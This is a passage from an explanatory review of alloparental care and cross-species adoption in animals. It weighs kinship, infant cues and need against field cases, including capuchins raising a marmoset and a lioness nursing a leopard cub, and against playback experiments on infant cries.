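# Cross-species adoption and alloparental care: whether care follows kinship, infant signals or need

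## What alloparental care is, and three accounts of what steers it

Hurt recounts in *Humans Are Likely the Only Animals That Keep Pets* that in 2004 researchers on a wildlife reserve in Brazil noticed a baby marmoset, about two months old, living with a group of capuchin monkeys, and that she stayed with them for over a year. According to the website Defector, two capuchin females mothered her, one after the other, although she belonged to a much smaller species.

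Alloparental care is care that an individual gives to young that are not its genetic offspring. It includes nursing, feeding, guarding, carrying and grooming, and the carer may be an older sibling, an aunt, a neighbour or a stranger. Allonursing is the nursing of another's young. Adoption is lasting care in which an adult takes over the main parental role for such young. In cross-fostering, people place young with foster parents of the same or another species.

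King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, restrict adoption to young of the carer's own species, which would exclude the marmoset. The wider sense, which includes other species, is more useful for asking what steers care, because young of another species are the clearest case of non-kin.

### How common each kind of care is

How common alloparental care is depends on how much of it a species must show before it counts. In *What is cooperative breeding in mammals and birds*, Ben Mocha, Scemama de Gialluly and colleagues proposed a threshold for calling a species a cooperative breeder, meaning that its members regularly help to rear each other's young. In at least one population, more than 5% of broods or litters must get such help, and the help must meet more than 5% of at least one kind of need that the young have. Older tallies, which used various definitions,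 found regular alloparental care in about 3% of mammal species and 9% of bird species.

Those figures are probably too low. In *An integrative, peer-reviewed and open-source cooperative-breeding database (Co-BreeD)*, Ben Mocha, Woith and colleagues (2025) went back to field records of individual broods and litters in 324 species. They found regular alloparental care in 17 of 57 mammal species that an earlier dataset had listed as having none, and in 16 of 97 such bird species. Their sample leans towards species in which someone had already looked for helpers, so it is not yet enough to correct the percentages for all mammals or all birds.

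Allonursing occurs in every major lineage of mammals. In *Revisiting non-offspring nursing*, MacLeod and Lukas (2014) examined group-living species with enough field data. They found regular allonursing in 37 of the 83 species in which most females breed, and in 7 of the 24 in which one female does most of the breeding and the others help. Within a species, it usually accounts for a small share of nursing. *Getting fat or getting help* reports that it makes up 13% of suckling events in tufted capuchins and around 3% in South American fur seals.

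Papers repeatedly give 120 as the number of mammal species reported to adopt. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* (Razik, Brown and colleagues, 2021) uses this figure, and *Adopting adoption* (Avital, Jablonka and Lachmann, 1998) gives "over 120" mammals and over 150 birds, citing reviews from 1982 and 1990. King and colleagues give the same number for alloparental care of every kind, so the count may be looser than it looks. It is also old, and it includes any species with at least one report, so it doesn't show how often any of them adopt.

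That frequency varies widely. King and colleagues recorded 11 adoptions among 326 young kangaroos (3%) and cite a rate of 0.2% for red squirrels. *Adopting Behavior and Breeding Biology of Avocets* (Lengyel 2001) reports that on Hungarian lakes, 13% of avocet chicks were adopted and 21% of families had at least one adopted chick. On the crowded beaches where northern elephant seals breed, storms and fights between males separate many pups from their mothers. *Infanticide Versus Adoption* (Pierotti 1991) collects figures showing that 5–10% of females raise a pup that isn't theirs in some years and over 90% do in others.

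Adoption across species is rare in the wild and seldom well documented. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful contact between primate groups, mentions two reports of adoption across genera: the marmoset adopted by capuchins, and a melon-headed whale calf adopted by a bottlenose dolphin. Reports of milder friendly behavior between species are much easier to find. *Heterospecific social behavior in primates* (2026) compiled 427 cases of primates interacting socially with other species, and play and grooming were by far the most common forms.

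Breeders of rare kangaroos and wallabies have long moved pouch young between mothers, and King and colleagues note that captive females readily accept a substitute of about the right age, even from another species. Cross-species adoption may therefore be rare in nature in large part because a wild mother with milk seldom meets an orphan of another species at the right age.

### Why "cues rather than kinship" is not a simple choice

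An animal's care for young can be explained in two ways. A proximate explanation describes how the animal produces the behaviour, through hormones, learning or a response to an infant's cry. An ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured the behaviour, or did not eliminate it, over generations. Both can be true of the same act. A female may feed an infant because it begged and because her ancestors left more descendants by feeding young that begged. Razik and colleagues make the related point that adoption may be rewarding to the adopter at the time even if it brings no evolutionary gain.

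In *On the Significance of Helping Behavior in Birds*, Ligon and Stacey divide the ultimate question into how helping originated in evolution and what function it serves now. Feeding other birds' nestlings may have begun as a general response to begging mouths that is widespread among birds with helpless young, and may since have acquired a function in some species.

An infant cue is any sight, sound, smell, touch or behaviour of young that triggers or sustains care. Care that responds to cues, as when a bird feeds whatever gapes at it, can still have evolved to help kin. Animals cannot inspect each other's genes, so selection for helping kin has to work through something the carer can sense. The simplest thing to use is often a cue that usually marks kin, such as being in the carer's own nest.

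An experiment on two species of frog shows how such a rule might look from outside. Male glassfrogs guard clutches of eggs in their territories. In the field study that *Alloparental care in glassfrogs* reports, the researchers placed unrelated clutches with males that were already guarding eggs and with males that were not. Guarding males adopted the new clutches and then tended all their eggs about equally often, while the others abandoned their territories. The males apparently did not tell related eggs from unrelated ones. Still, if the eggs around a guarding male are normally his, then a rule of "guard what is here while guarding" serves his own offspring without his ever recognising them. (It may serve him in another way too, since males that adopted went on to gain new clutches.)

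Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, makes the argument more exact. Selection favours helping when

$$rB > C$$

where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper, with benefit and cost both measured in surviving offspring. Relatedness is roughly the chance that two individuals share a given gene through recent common descent. It is 0.5 between parent and offspring or between full siblings, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0 between strangers.

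Suppose that rearing a young animal means the carer has one fewer future offspring, and that the young animal has three more offspring than it would have had without the care. For a full sibling, *rB* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours the care. For a half-sibling, it is 0.75, which is below 1, so selection does not favour it. In vampire bat colonies, where Razik and colleagues put average relatedness at around 0.08, care for a random colony member would need to add more than 12.5 offspring to outweigh the carer's loss of one.

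Now suppose that nine in ten of the young in a carer's nest are her own and the tenth is a stranger's. If she feeds them all, average relatedness is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and *rB* is 1.35. Feeding whatever is in the nest therefore gives a net gain of 0.35 per young animal, even though a tenth of the care goes to strangers. A carer who could pick out every stranger without any loss of fitness would do better, at 0.9 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.45. But a carer who checks may also reject some of her own young. If she rejected more than about 22% of them, she would gain less than the 0.35 she would get by feeding everything.

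These numbers are invented, but Razik and colleagues describe the same trade-off for real parents, who must weigh occasionally caring for the wrong young against failing to respond to their own. In the example, the rule exists entirely because of kinship, though an observer who saw only the stranger being fed might conclude that kinship was irrelevant.

Pierotti argues that selection should favour any trait that helps a lost or badly fed youngster get care from adults other than its parents, and should also favour adults that avoid giving it. He expects the young to win most of these contests, since a youngster that fails dies, whereas an adult that gives in generally loses only time, energy and perhaps some future reproduction. If he is right, selection favours infant cues that work on other adults as well as on parents, for whom the response evolved.

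### The standard explanations

Biologists usually explain care for others' young in one of five ways, all of them ultimate:

- Kin selection: the young are relatives, and carry copies of the carer's genes.
- Reciprocity: the carer gets comparable help in return.
- Practice at parenting: the carer gains skill that it later uses on its own young.
- Larger groups: surviving young enlarge the group, and the carer is better off in a larger one.
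- Misdirected care: care that evolved for the carer's own young goes to others, without benefit to the carer's genes.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same animal. A sister who helps at a nest might be both aiding kin and getting practice. The list is longer for some groups of animals. For primates, *Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)* adds gaining a future ally, gaining access to the mother as a mate, and "simply attraction towards young infants". Attraction to infants, however, is a proximate mechanism that could exist for any of the other reasons, so evidence that a monkey finds infants attractive doesn't count against kin selection or for misdirected care.

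Avital and colleagues suggest, more unusually, that the habit of adopting could spread by learning, without any genetic advantage. In their model, young learn a parenting style from whoever rears them. Let *p* be the chance that a youngster learns the adopting style from an adopter, and *Q* the chance that an adopter takes in a stray it meets. Adopters rear their own young plus some born to non-adopters, so while adopters are rare, their numbers change by a factor of *p*(1 + *Q*) each generation. The habit spreads if that factor exceeds 1. If adopters take in every stray (*Q* = 1), more than half of the young they raise must learn the style. The model assumes that adopting does not reduce an adopter's fitness, and Avital and colleagues cite eiders and barnacle geese in support, though they find that the habit can also survive a small loss of fitness. The model shows that adoption could spread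 this way but leaves open whether it does in any wild population.

### Three hypotheses and where they part

What steers care in the living animal is a separate matter, and there are three main candidates.

According to the kin hypothesis, relatedness steers care, so unrelated young receive it only by error. Under the cue hypothesis, infant cues steer care, no matter what produces them. Under the role hypothesis, care depends on whether a young animal is dependent and in need, and it adjusts as the animal's needs change.

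All three have to work through the senses, since an animal can't perceive need or relatedness directly. A mother bird can tell that a nestling is hungry because it gapes and calls. This threatens to make the cue hypothesis true by definition, so testing it requires separating relatedness, cues and need, which usually occur together. A mother's own pup looks, smells and sounds like a pup and also needs milk, so all three hypotheses predict that she will nurse it. The informative cases are those in which the hypotheses predict care for different animals, or in which one of the three factors changes while the others stay the same.

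One such case involves a lookalike, which is something that gives infant cues but is not a dependent young animal in need of care. An example is a loudspeaker that plays begging calls beside a nest. A cuckoo chick does not count as a lookalike, because it is a helpless young bird that will starve if nobody feeds it.

| Case | Kin hypothesis | Cue hypothesis | Role hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated young in need | No care, unless the carer mistakes them for kin | Care, if they give the usual cues | Care, if the carer can detect the need |
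| Related young without the usual cues | Care continues, if the carer can still identify them | Care weakens or never starts | Care continues, if the need shows in some other way |
| Lookalike with no needs | No care, unless the carer mistakes it for kin | Care for as long as the cues last | Care may start, but stops once the lack of need becomes apparent |
| Young whose needs change | Care may change with need, but only for kin | Care changes only when the cues do | Care changes in amount and kind to fit the need |

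The first case, an orphan adopted by a foster mother, gets into the news but is rather weak evidence. It counts against a strict kin hypothesis if the foster mother could have told that the orphan wasn't hers. It doesn't show whether she responded to cues or to need, because the orphan is both crying and hungry.

Imitation infants better distinguish the cue and role hypotheses, provided that the carer has time and opportunity to discover that they aren't real. If a bird responds to a loudspeaker for ten seconds, this shows only that the sound can start the behaviour, which both hypotheses allow. If the bird kept bringing food for days with nothing there to eat it, that would be hard to reconcile with the role hypothesis. The hypotheses also make different predictions about a youngster that keeps begging after it has had enough. The cue hypothesis predicts that the carer will keep bringing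 food, while the role hypothesis predicts that feeding will taper off.

How adults treat related young that lack the usual cues is hard to interpret. A mother who rejects her own pup because its smell has changed is using smell, but she may do so because smell usually helps mothers of her species keep their milk for their own offspring. In that case, kin selection explains the rule even though it led her to reject her own pup.

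There is no reason to expect one account to hold for all animals. Location can identify young that stay in a nest, but not young that wander in a crowd. What steers care may also change in the same animal within a season. Pierotti describes lactating black-tailed prairie dogs that enter other females' burrows and kill the pups, including those of close kin, destroying more than 30% of all litters. Once the surviving young come above ground, females often suckle unrelated ones with no apparent discrimination. The early behaviour fits the kin hypothesis only in its narrowest form, in which a female cares for her own litter but not her sister's, while the later behaviour fits the cue or the role hypothesis. Pierotti's explanation is that a female can be certain a pup in another's burrow is not hers, but litters mix above ground, so attacking strangers there risks hurting her own young.

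## Recorded adoptions across species in the wild

There are few detailed records of wild animals caring for young of another species. The most detailed describe two capuchins that raised a marmoset, a dolphin that raised a whale calf, a lioness that nursed a leopard cub, and a dozen blackbirds that fed young fieldfares. The details of each case matter because the occurrence of care alone doesn't show whether the adult responded to the infant's signals or to its need.

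### The marmoset and the capuchins

*Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys* (Izar, Verderane and colleagues, 2006) describes a marmoset, later named Fortunata, who was already clinging to an adult female capuchin when observers first saw her on 3 March 2004. The researchers did not know where she came from, or whether a capuchin had picked her up or she had climbed on herself. The two people who put out food for the capuchins as part of an ecotourism scheme saw her several times a week from then on. In January 2005 a researcher followed the group for 42 hours and compared her with Piau, a capuchin of about the same age.

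The first carer, Chiquinha, carried the marmoset until July 2004, when a second female, Dendê, took over. Chiquinha gave birth the following January, and Izar and colleagues estimate that she conceived a few weeks before she stopped carrying. But they also give the length of a capuchin pregnancy as 155–160 days, which would mean she conceived in the second week of August, after the handover, so the pregnancy probably didn't cause it.

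It is unclear how much milk Fortunata, the marmoset, got. Izar and colleagues describe Chiquinha as nursing her but do not report whether Chiquinha was lactating. Dendê probably wasn't, since her youngest living offspring was about three years old, but Fortunata still took up a nursing position on her in January. Marmosets are almost fully independent by 9–12 weeks of age, so Fortunata would have needed milk for only a few weeks.

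The capuchins carried and protected Fortunata, the marmoset, and gave her access to food. Dendê fetched her about 1.4 times in every ten hours of observation, when other capuchins gave alarm calls or when Fortunata fell behind and called insistently. One photograph shows Fortunata taking a piece of cracked palm nut from her adoptive mother's hand, and even the dominant male let her pick up his leftovers. Young capuchins, which were much heavier than Fortunata, used less force when they played with her.

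The amount of maternal care did not differ significantly between the marmoset and Piau. This is surprising because a marmoset of that age doesn't normally need any. Perhaps the capuchins gave capuchin-style care to any animal that kept behaving like an infant, as the cue hypothesis predicts. Alternatively, Fortunata may have needed help for longer than she would have among marmosets, since she couldn't leap the gaps between trees that capuchins cross easily. Izar and colleagues note that she behaved like an infant for longer than marmosets usually do, which is consistent with both explanations.

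The capuchins' care had gaps where the habits of the two species differ. Marmosets, unlike capuchins, use calls to coordinate feeding with their infants. Fortunata called for many minutes at a stretch while the capuchins cracked nuts, but they did not visibly respond. Once she was apparently alone for five hours. In late April 2005 she arrived at the feeding site alone on three days, and nobody saw her after 3 May.

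Izar and colleagues think the adoption placed little burden on the carers. An adult marmoset weighs about a tenth as much as an adult capuchin, and people were supplying food, although in January this food accounted for less than 5% of the group's foraging activity. They don't formally reject any of the standard explanations, but they see the case as support for the primatologist Maestripieri's suggestion that female primates in general have the potential to adopt unrelated infants. Maestripieri explains such adoption as misdirected care, a by-product of mechanisms that evolved to bond mothers to their own infants. Capuchins in some other regions eat small monkeys, including a close relative of this marmoset, so the group could have treated the marmoset as prey when they first met it.

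### The whale calf and the dolphin

In 2014, a female bottlenose dolphin known as Thaïs, living at Rangiroa Atoll in French Polynesia, had what was presumably her first calf. Two months later a second calf joined the pair, a male about a month old with a short, blunt beak. Carzon, Delfour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-genus adoptions in delphinids*, identify him as a presumed melon-headed whale, a member of the dolphin family from a different genus. They say "presumed" because they identified him by appearance, without genetic data, according to ScienceAlert's *For the first time scientists have seen dolphins adopting the orphaned calf*.

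Tennenhouse (2019) reported for National Geographic that observers twice saw Thaïs nurse the newcomer. He swam beneath her in the usual infant position and repeatedly shoved her own calf out of it. Dolphin mothers normally look after one calf at a time. The whale did most of the adjusting, by socialising with young dolphins and joining in when they surfed and leapt in the waves. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Thaïs changed her care to suit him.

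It is hard to tell how the adoption affected her own calf. Carzon told Baleines en direct, a whale-research website, that both young appeared to be in good health. Around the turn of 2016, however, the dolphin calf disappeared at about 18 months old, before the usual weaning age of about four years for bottlenose dolphins. ScienceAlert reports that the researchers suggested she may have received too little care because she was competing with the adopted calf. She may also have weaned early or died of something unrelated.

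The adopted calf stayed with Thaïs for about three years, roughly until weaning age. In April 2018, according to a witness, he stranded alive with deep wounds on his head. People returned him to the sea, and the researchers never saw him again. Carzon said the wounds, as described, resembled bottlenose dolphin bites. If so, the dolphins that tolerated him as a calf may have stopped doing so as he grew up.

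Carzon and colleagues reject kin selection because Thaïs and the calf were of different species. They also think it unlikely that she was practising parenthood, because she already had a calf of her own. This second argument is weaker, since a first-time mother still has things to learn, though it's hard to see what she would learn from having a competing calf. They point instead to her inexperience and her personality (she was already well known for tolerating divers), and they call the behaviour non-adaptive. Kirsty MacLeod, a behavioural ecologist whom Tennenhouse interviewed, thought that the timing mattered most, since the calf arrived when Thaïs was bonding with her own newborn.

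Carzon and colleagues also propose that the calf played a major part by persistently starting and maintaining the association, including after Thaïs's own calf had gone. This agrees with Pierotti's argument that selection favours young that can extract care from adults other than their parents. It also makes the adult's behaviour easier to explain. If a calf keeps coming back, the mother needs only a weak tendency to refuse strangers, not a tendency to seek them out.

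The proposal is plausible but untested. Nobody saw the first meeting, and there is no comparison case of a less persistent calf. Bottlenose dolphins sometimes take calves of other species for a few hours or days. Carzon thought it unlikely that Thaïs had taken the calf, but said in Divernet's *How a melonhead became a bottlenose* (2019) that another dolphin might have taken him as a newborn. If so, a dolphin made the first contact, and the calf's persistence helps to explain only how he came to settle with Thaïs and why he stayed.

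### The leopard cub and the lioness

According to Nautilus' *Why Do Animals Adopt?* (2024), adult lions that meet a young leopard usually kill it on the spot, and adult leopards do the same to lion cubs.

In late December 2018, forest staff in the Gir Forest of western India found a male leopard cub, about two months old, with a lioness and her two cubs. Mayer (2020), in *Asiatic lioness adopts leopard cub*, quotes the report by Dheeraj Mittal, Stotra Chakrabarti and two colleagues in *Ecosphere*. Over the next month and a half, the leopard suckled from the lioness, ate from her kills and played with her cubs. Mittal, a forest official, said in Udayavani's *Guj* (2019) that the lioness kept watch for other lions that might kill him.

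Nobody saw how the cub came to be there. Chakrabarti told The Hindu that the team later spotted an old female leopard where they had first found him. She may have been his mother and may have abandoned him, but they couldn't tell whether she was lactating.

The family's small recorded range might suggest that the lioness adjusted her behaviour to the leopard. Camera traps recorded the family within 2.6 square kilometres, whereas an adult lioness has a home range of about 35. The researchers attribute this to the limited mobility of the cubs, especially the leopard. But a lioness with two small cubs of her own might have stayed close to them anyway, and data from a single waterhole give a poor estimate of her range.

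The leopard died on 11 February 2019. His body had no external wounds, and an autopsy found a femoral hernia present since birth. The published accounts mention no harm to the lioness's own cubs, though six weeks is a short time to detect any.

Mittal and colleagues classify the adoption as a non-adaptive "reproductive error". The term can mean that the carer mistook the youngster for her own, or only that caring for it did not help pass on her genes. Chakrabarti's explanation in The Hindu allows for both. The nursing mother had lost her first litter, and her hormones may have overridden her recognition of the oddly spotted cub, or she may not have recognised him as odd.

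The kin hypothesis fits this case only if the lioness mistook the cub for her own. Lions ordinarily treat leopards as enemies, so they can presumably tell them apart from lions, which makes a mistake less likely here than between two similar bird species. But this does not show how well a nursing lioness can distinguish very young cubs, and nobody tested this one.

### The blackbirds and the fieldfares

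Blackbirds and fieldfares are both thrushes, and their young look alike up to a certain age. They breed at about the same time in two parks in Szczecin, Poland, where Wysocki, Wawryniuk and colleagues studied blackbirds for *Adoption and feeding of fieldfare nestlings and fledglings by European blackbird* (2023). Unlike the mammal researchers, the team also had records of all the nests where nothing unusual happened. They recorded 2,905 blackbird broods between 1997 and 2022, and have put coloured rings on over 90% of the blackbirds every year since 2000.

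In that time they saw 11 blackbirds feed fieldfare fledglings (young that have left the nest) and one feed nestlings. They counted a fledgling as adopted if a blackbird fed it at least twice on at least one day, a much lower standard than researchers would apply to dolphins. Several cases were recorded on only one day, and the longest lasted 17 days.

Of the 11 birds that fed fledglings, five were female and six male. Four had lost their nests to predators two to four days earlier, six had living fledglings of their own, and the history of the last was unknown. In Wysocki and colleagues' list of cases, three of the six with living fledglings left them entirely to their partners, and the other three fed their own young as well. This conflicts with their statement that all six left their young entirely to their partners.

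Adoption was recorded less often after a brood failed (4 of 1,897 broods, about 0.2%) than after one succeeded (6 of 1,008, about 0.6%). The opposite would be expected if adoption mainly gave bereaved parents a substitute for lost young. But there were only ten cases, and if adoption were equally likely after failure and success, an excess after success at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

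The one case at a nest, found in June 2022, is more informative than all the cases involving fledglings. A male blackbird had three two-day-old chicks in his own nest, but he fed five five-day-old fieldfare chicks in a nest five metres away. Observers never saw him feed his own chicks. He fed the fieldfare chicks about 0.8 times per nestling per hour, a normal rate for a male blackbird and close to the average of 0.9 for each fieldfare parent. Both fieldfare parents were alive and feeding their young, and he chased them away twice.

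His mate fed those chicks alone, and only 7% of females in the population fed at a higher rate. A predator killed one chick on 22 June, and probably only one of the three reached fledging age. It is impossible to say whether his help would have saved another. He kept feeding the fieldfares until 2 July, nine days after they left the nest.

This bird cared for the fieldfare chicks instead of his own, although his own were related to him and had the greater unmet need. The fieldfare chicks were dependent but already had two working parents, while his own had one. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that five older chicks may have begged more loudly than three that had barely hatched. If so, this is the best evidence for the cue hypothesis among the wild cases. But he may instead have followed a rule such as "feed the chicks in my nest" and mistaken the fieldfares' nest for his own, which would fit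 with his chasing away the fieldfare parents.

Wysocki and colleagues think mistaken identity is the most reasonable explanation for all their cases. They point out that blackbirds fed fieldfares but never the reverse. Fieldfares often nest in colonies, where strange fledglings are more likely to turn up, so they may be better at recognising their own. The argument would be stronger if the two species had received equal attention. The park had about 60 pairs of blackbirds and 30 of fieldfares, and the team ringed only about 5% of the fieldfares. Another possible explanation is that adopters gain practice at parenting. This would fit an earlier study of the same population, in which young males were the most likely to adopt other blackbirds' fledglings. The fieldfare cases show no such pattern, but there are few of them.

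Other birds have also helped young that already had parents to feed them. *Discovery of interspecific alloparental care of silver‐eared mesia nestlings by a mountain bulbul* (Liu, Li and Liang, 2024) describes a nest in southwestern China where a camera recorded a mountain bulbul feeding the mesia chicks over five days. The bulbul made 30 feeding visits, while the parents made 157. It removed droppings four times and the parents did so five times. It also brought berries, whereas the parents brought mainly insects. The father chased the bulbul away and once attacked it, but the chicks begged from any bird that came near. Liu and colleagues suspect that the bulbul had lost its own brood, though they searched for a bulbul nest and found none.

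A 2021 count included 186 reported cases of care between bird species, excluding care by the hosts of cuckoos and other birds that lay in others' nests. The cases involved 107 species, less than 2% of all bird species.

### The 427 primate encounters

A much larger collection now exists for primates. *Heterospecific social behavior in primates*, a review led by Cyril Grueter of the University of Oxford, covers 427 cases involving 88 primate species and 127 partner species, 72 of them other primates. Of these cases, 303 came from scientific literature, 58 from photographs and videos, and 66 from a survey emailed to about 250 researchers, 37 of whom replied. The team searched for photographs and videos using phrases such as "unusual animal friends" and "animal odd couples", then excluded footage that looked staged, heavily edited or ambiguous.

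University of Oxford's *Monkey friendships with dogs, deer, and pigs offer clues to the evolutionary* (2026) presents the 427 interactions as friendly. Most were, but the researchers classified 26 as abusive, and some were sexual. In 13 cases the other animal died from violent handling: seven birds, three primates, two pangolins and a cat.

Primates initiated 144 of the 219 cases in which the direction was known, and both sides took part in initiating another 72. The other species initiated only three, in which dogs (twice) and a lion (once) carried a primate. This is the opposite of what Carzon and colleagues propose for the whale calf, but the comparison is loose because most of the primate cases were play or grooming rather than responses to an orphan.

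Very few of the 427 interactions amounted to adoption. The review has no separate category for adoption, and nursing was so rare that the team left it out of the statistical tests. The researchers name three examples as the nearest equivalents to human pet-keeping: the marmoset, a chicken that a macaque looked after in an Israeli zoo, and a kitten kept by Koko, a captive gorilla. Only the marmoset's carers were wild. Grueter writes in Scientific American that most of the interactions were probably fairly short.

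An animal can carry an infant without caring for it. In one case from the review, three female spider monkeys took turns carrying a baby howler monkey that they may have stolen. Each tried to take it from the others by pulling its limbs. One rested for half an hour with the infant pinned beneath her while it called loudly, and it died soon afterwards. *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that five male capuchins on an island in Panama carried at least eleven infant howlers.

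In the review, Grueter and his colleagues also tested an idea close to the cue hypothesis. They expected adult primates to direct friendly behaviour particularly towards immature animals, because of their infantile features. In the 81 cases with enough information, 44 recipients were adults and 37 were immature, not a significant difference. Adult females, the group most likely to respond to infants, directed friendly behaviour towards adults more often than immature animals, in 25 cases compared with 9.

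This counts against the broad claim that an infantile appearance draws friendly attention across species. It is weaker evidence about parental care, because the test includes grooming, which adults commonly give to other adults. The researchers suggest that mothers may have kept their infants out of reach. We can't tell whether the primates preferred infants or adults of the other species without knowing how many of each they met.

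### What such records can bear

The well-observed cases of the marmoset and the whale calf are enough to show that wild females can give months or years of care to young that look very unlike their own, without a human placing the young with them. Finding out how readily animals do this, or why, requires more than a collection of cases.

Many records cover only part of the animals' time together. In August 2021, people off western Iceland saw a female killer whale with a thin newborn pilot whale at her side. Nobody had recorded her with a calf of her own, and researchers suggested that she might have taken the newborn and been trying to adopt it, according to Dalhousie University (2023). The news spread under headlines such as Salon's *For the first time, an orca was seen raising another whale species'* (2023) young, although the observation had lasted only 21 minutes.

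Baumgartner, Selbmann and colleagues (2025) give that figure in *Interactions Between Killer Whales (Orcinus orca) and Neonate Long‐Finned Pilot Whales* and describe two later sightings, each with a different group of killer whales. They watched a newborn pilot whale among killer whales for nearly three hours in 2022 and another for about an hour in 2023. The 2023 calf swam beside an adult female, later moved ahead of the group as if to get away, and at one point rose out of the water on a killer whale's back. The next morning, the calf was no longer with the killer whales.

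Killer whales in the North Pacific swim alongside and carry porpoises that they harass and kill without eating. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore could not decide whether the same behaviour towards a calf was play, hunting practice or care. In Scientific American's *Friend or Food*, Baumgartner declined to call it adoption because the contact was brief and none of the females was producing milk. An observer who had seen the spider monkeys carry the baby howler for 21 minutes might well have reported an adoption too.

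People are also more likely to notice and publish striking cases. The Gir lions are among the most closely watched carnivores in Asia. The only other lioness recorded nursing a leopard cub in the wild, in Tanzania in 2017, was wearing a radio collar (DW, *Lioness nurses leopard cub*, 2017). That association lasted one day. In Smithsonian magazine's *Do Monkeys Keep Pets?*, Cédric Sueur, who studies the macaques that ride deer in Japan, said the primate review's numbers "describe where scientists and cameras have been". Grueter and his colleagues make much the same point, and describe their review as a source of hypotheses rather than an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

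Refusals are the largest gap in the published record. Suppose lionesses with cubs come across 1,000 young leopards, nurse two, and kill or ignore the rest. If people report both nursings but only one in 500 of the other encounters, the record will contain about two of each, and a lioness will seem as likely to nurse a leopard cub as not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

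Even the Szczecin study of 2,905 broods does not fill this gap. It gives the number of broods per adoption, but not how often a fieldfare fledgling begged from a blackbird and was not fed. Wysocki and colleagues sometimes saw fledglings beg from adults, but excluded those cases unless feeding followed. Counting them too would have shown how often begging works, which is close to what is needed to test the cue hypothesis in the field.

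Selective survival can also make care look better fitted to the adoptee than it is. A stray infant probably survives long enough for researchers to study it only if it can live on what the carer already provides. Fortunata could cling without support, as a baby capuchin does, and the leopard cub could drink a lioness's milk. A good match between care and need in the surviving cases is therefore weak support for the role hypothesis, unless observers saw the carer change her behaviour. The gentler play with the marmoset is the clearest example of such a change, but it didn't involve feeding or protection. The same reasoning applies to the whale calf's persistence, because a calf that gave up after an hour would not have been recorded as an adoption.

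## How infant signals trigger care

Field records of adoption leave out most of the occasions when an infant called and no adult responded. Experimenters can count failures to respond by playing a recorded cry through a loudspeaker, or by recolouring a chick's mouth, and noting which adults respond. Playback also lets them test the effect of the cry without an infant present that could be related to the adults or need care.

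### Cries, mouths, contact and size

The cry is the best-studied infant cue in mammals. *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal in the voice of kittens* cites studies in which the calls of isolated infants triggered maternal care in hoofed mammals, carnivores, primates, bats and rodents. According to the review *Mother–Young Bonding*, rat pups separated from their mother call at about 44 kHz, far above the range of human hearing, and the calls prompt her to fetch and groom them. A kitten's calls can prompt its mother to look for it and take up a nursing position.

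Lingle, Wyman and colleagues (2012), in *What makes a cry a cry?*, point out that biologists usually classify the sounds of non-human infants by whether the infant is hungry, alone or caught by a predator, but don't do this for human babies. Here, "distress call" covers all of these sounds. Distress calls share many features across species. Root-Gutteridge, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response to conspecific vs. heterospecific distress cries*, describe them as typically loud and high, with rough or broken stretches and a pitch that follows a simple slope. One proposed reason is that infants control their vocal folds too weakly to produce anything more elaborate. If so, a seal pup and a fawn may sound alike simply because both are immature mammals.

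Smell and touch work only when carer and infant are close together, but calls also carry over long distances. *Mother-Young Recognition in Ungulates* (2006) notes that this range matters particularly for hoofed mammals whose young lie hidden, because mother and offspring have to call to find each other again. An infant can also make contact itself by clinging to a female, who then carries it unless she acts to stop it. When observers first saw the marmoset that capuchins adopted in Brazil, she was already holding on to a female.

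Small size can act as a cue even when the carer can't see the infant, because smaller animals tend to have higher voices. In *Size does matter* (2015), Chabert, Colin and colleagues recorded young Nile crocodiles and found that the mean pitch of their calls fell from about 640 Hz in animals 20–40 cm long to about 440 Hz in those 80–120 cm long. They then played calls to wild females that were attending nests or hatchlings in the Okavango Delta in Botswana. Hatchlings' calls attracted seven of nine females, five of them to within a metre. Of the seven females that heard larger juveniles' calls, three stayed put and two retreated.

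A follow-up in a zoo used artificial tones that copied the rise and fall of a young crocodile's call. More females approached when the tone had a hatchling's pitch than when it had the lower pitch of a larger juvenile, and the lower tone attracted no more females than a steady one. The zoo females were in groups, and nobody knew which of them had eggs, so this is weaker evidence about mothers than the Okavango work.

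Smaller crocodiles are easier prey, so a mother who responds less as her young grow is adjusting to their need for protection, as the role hypothesis predicts. But the zoo test suggests that pitch alone can make mothers adjust their response, even with no young crocodile present. In the wild, pitch and vulnerability normally change together, so a mother who responds to pitch will also adjust her care to how vulnerable her young are.

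Nestling birds beg with calls and with a gape, an open and often brightly coloured mouth. Other species rear the chicks of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) describes a yellow patch of skin on each of the chick's wings that closely matches its gape. According to *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, this patch induces the hosts to bring food, so it can apparently substitute in part for a gape.

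Exaggerating a cue doesn't always strengthen the response, however. Biologists long supposed that the common cuckoo chick's vivid red gape was a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that gets a stronger response than the natural one. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested this by reddening the mouths of the hosts' own nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers fed these chicks no more than the others.

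The cuckoo chick's calls seem to matter more. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings* cites evidence that one cuckoo chick's calls stimulate reed warblers as much as a whole brood of their own, and that the calls raise feeding rates in red-winged blackbirds. But in the study's own experiment, cuckoo calls made barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, bring their chicks less food.

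### The deer experiments

Research on deer shows that an infant's cry can attract adults of another species. In early playback work, white-tailed deer mothers approached a loudspeaker only when it played the distress calls of white-tailed fawns, while mule deer mothers approached for the fawns of either species. The obvious explanation was that white-tailed deer listen for something distinctive of their own species and mule deer for something more general.

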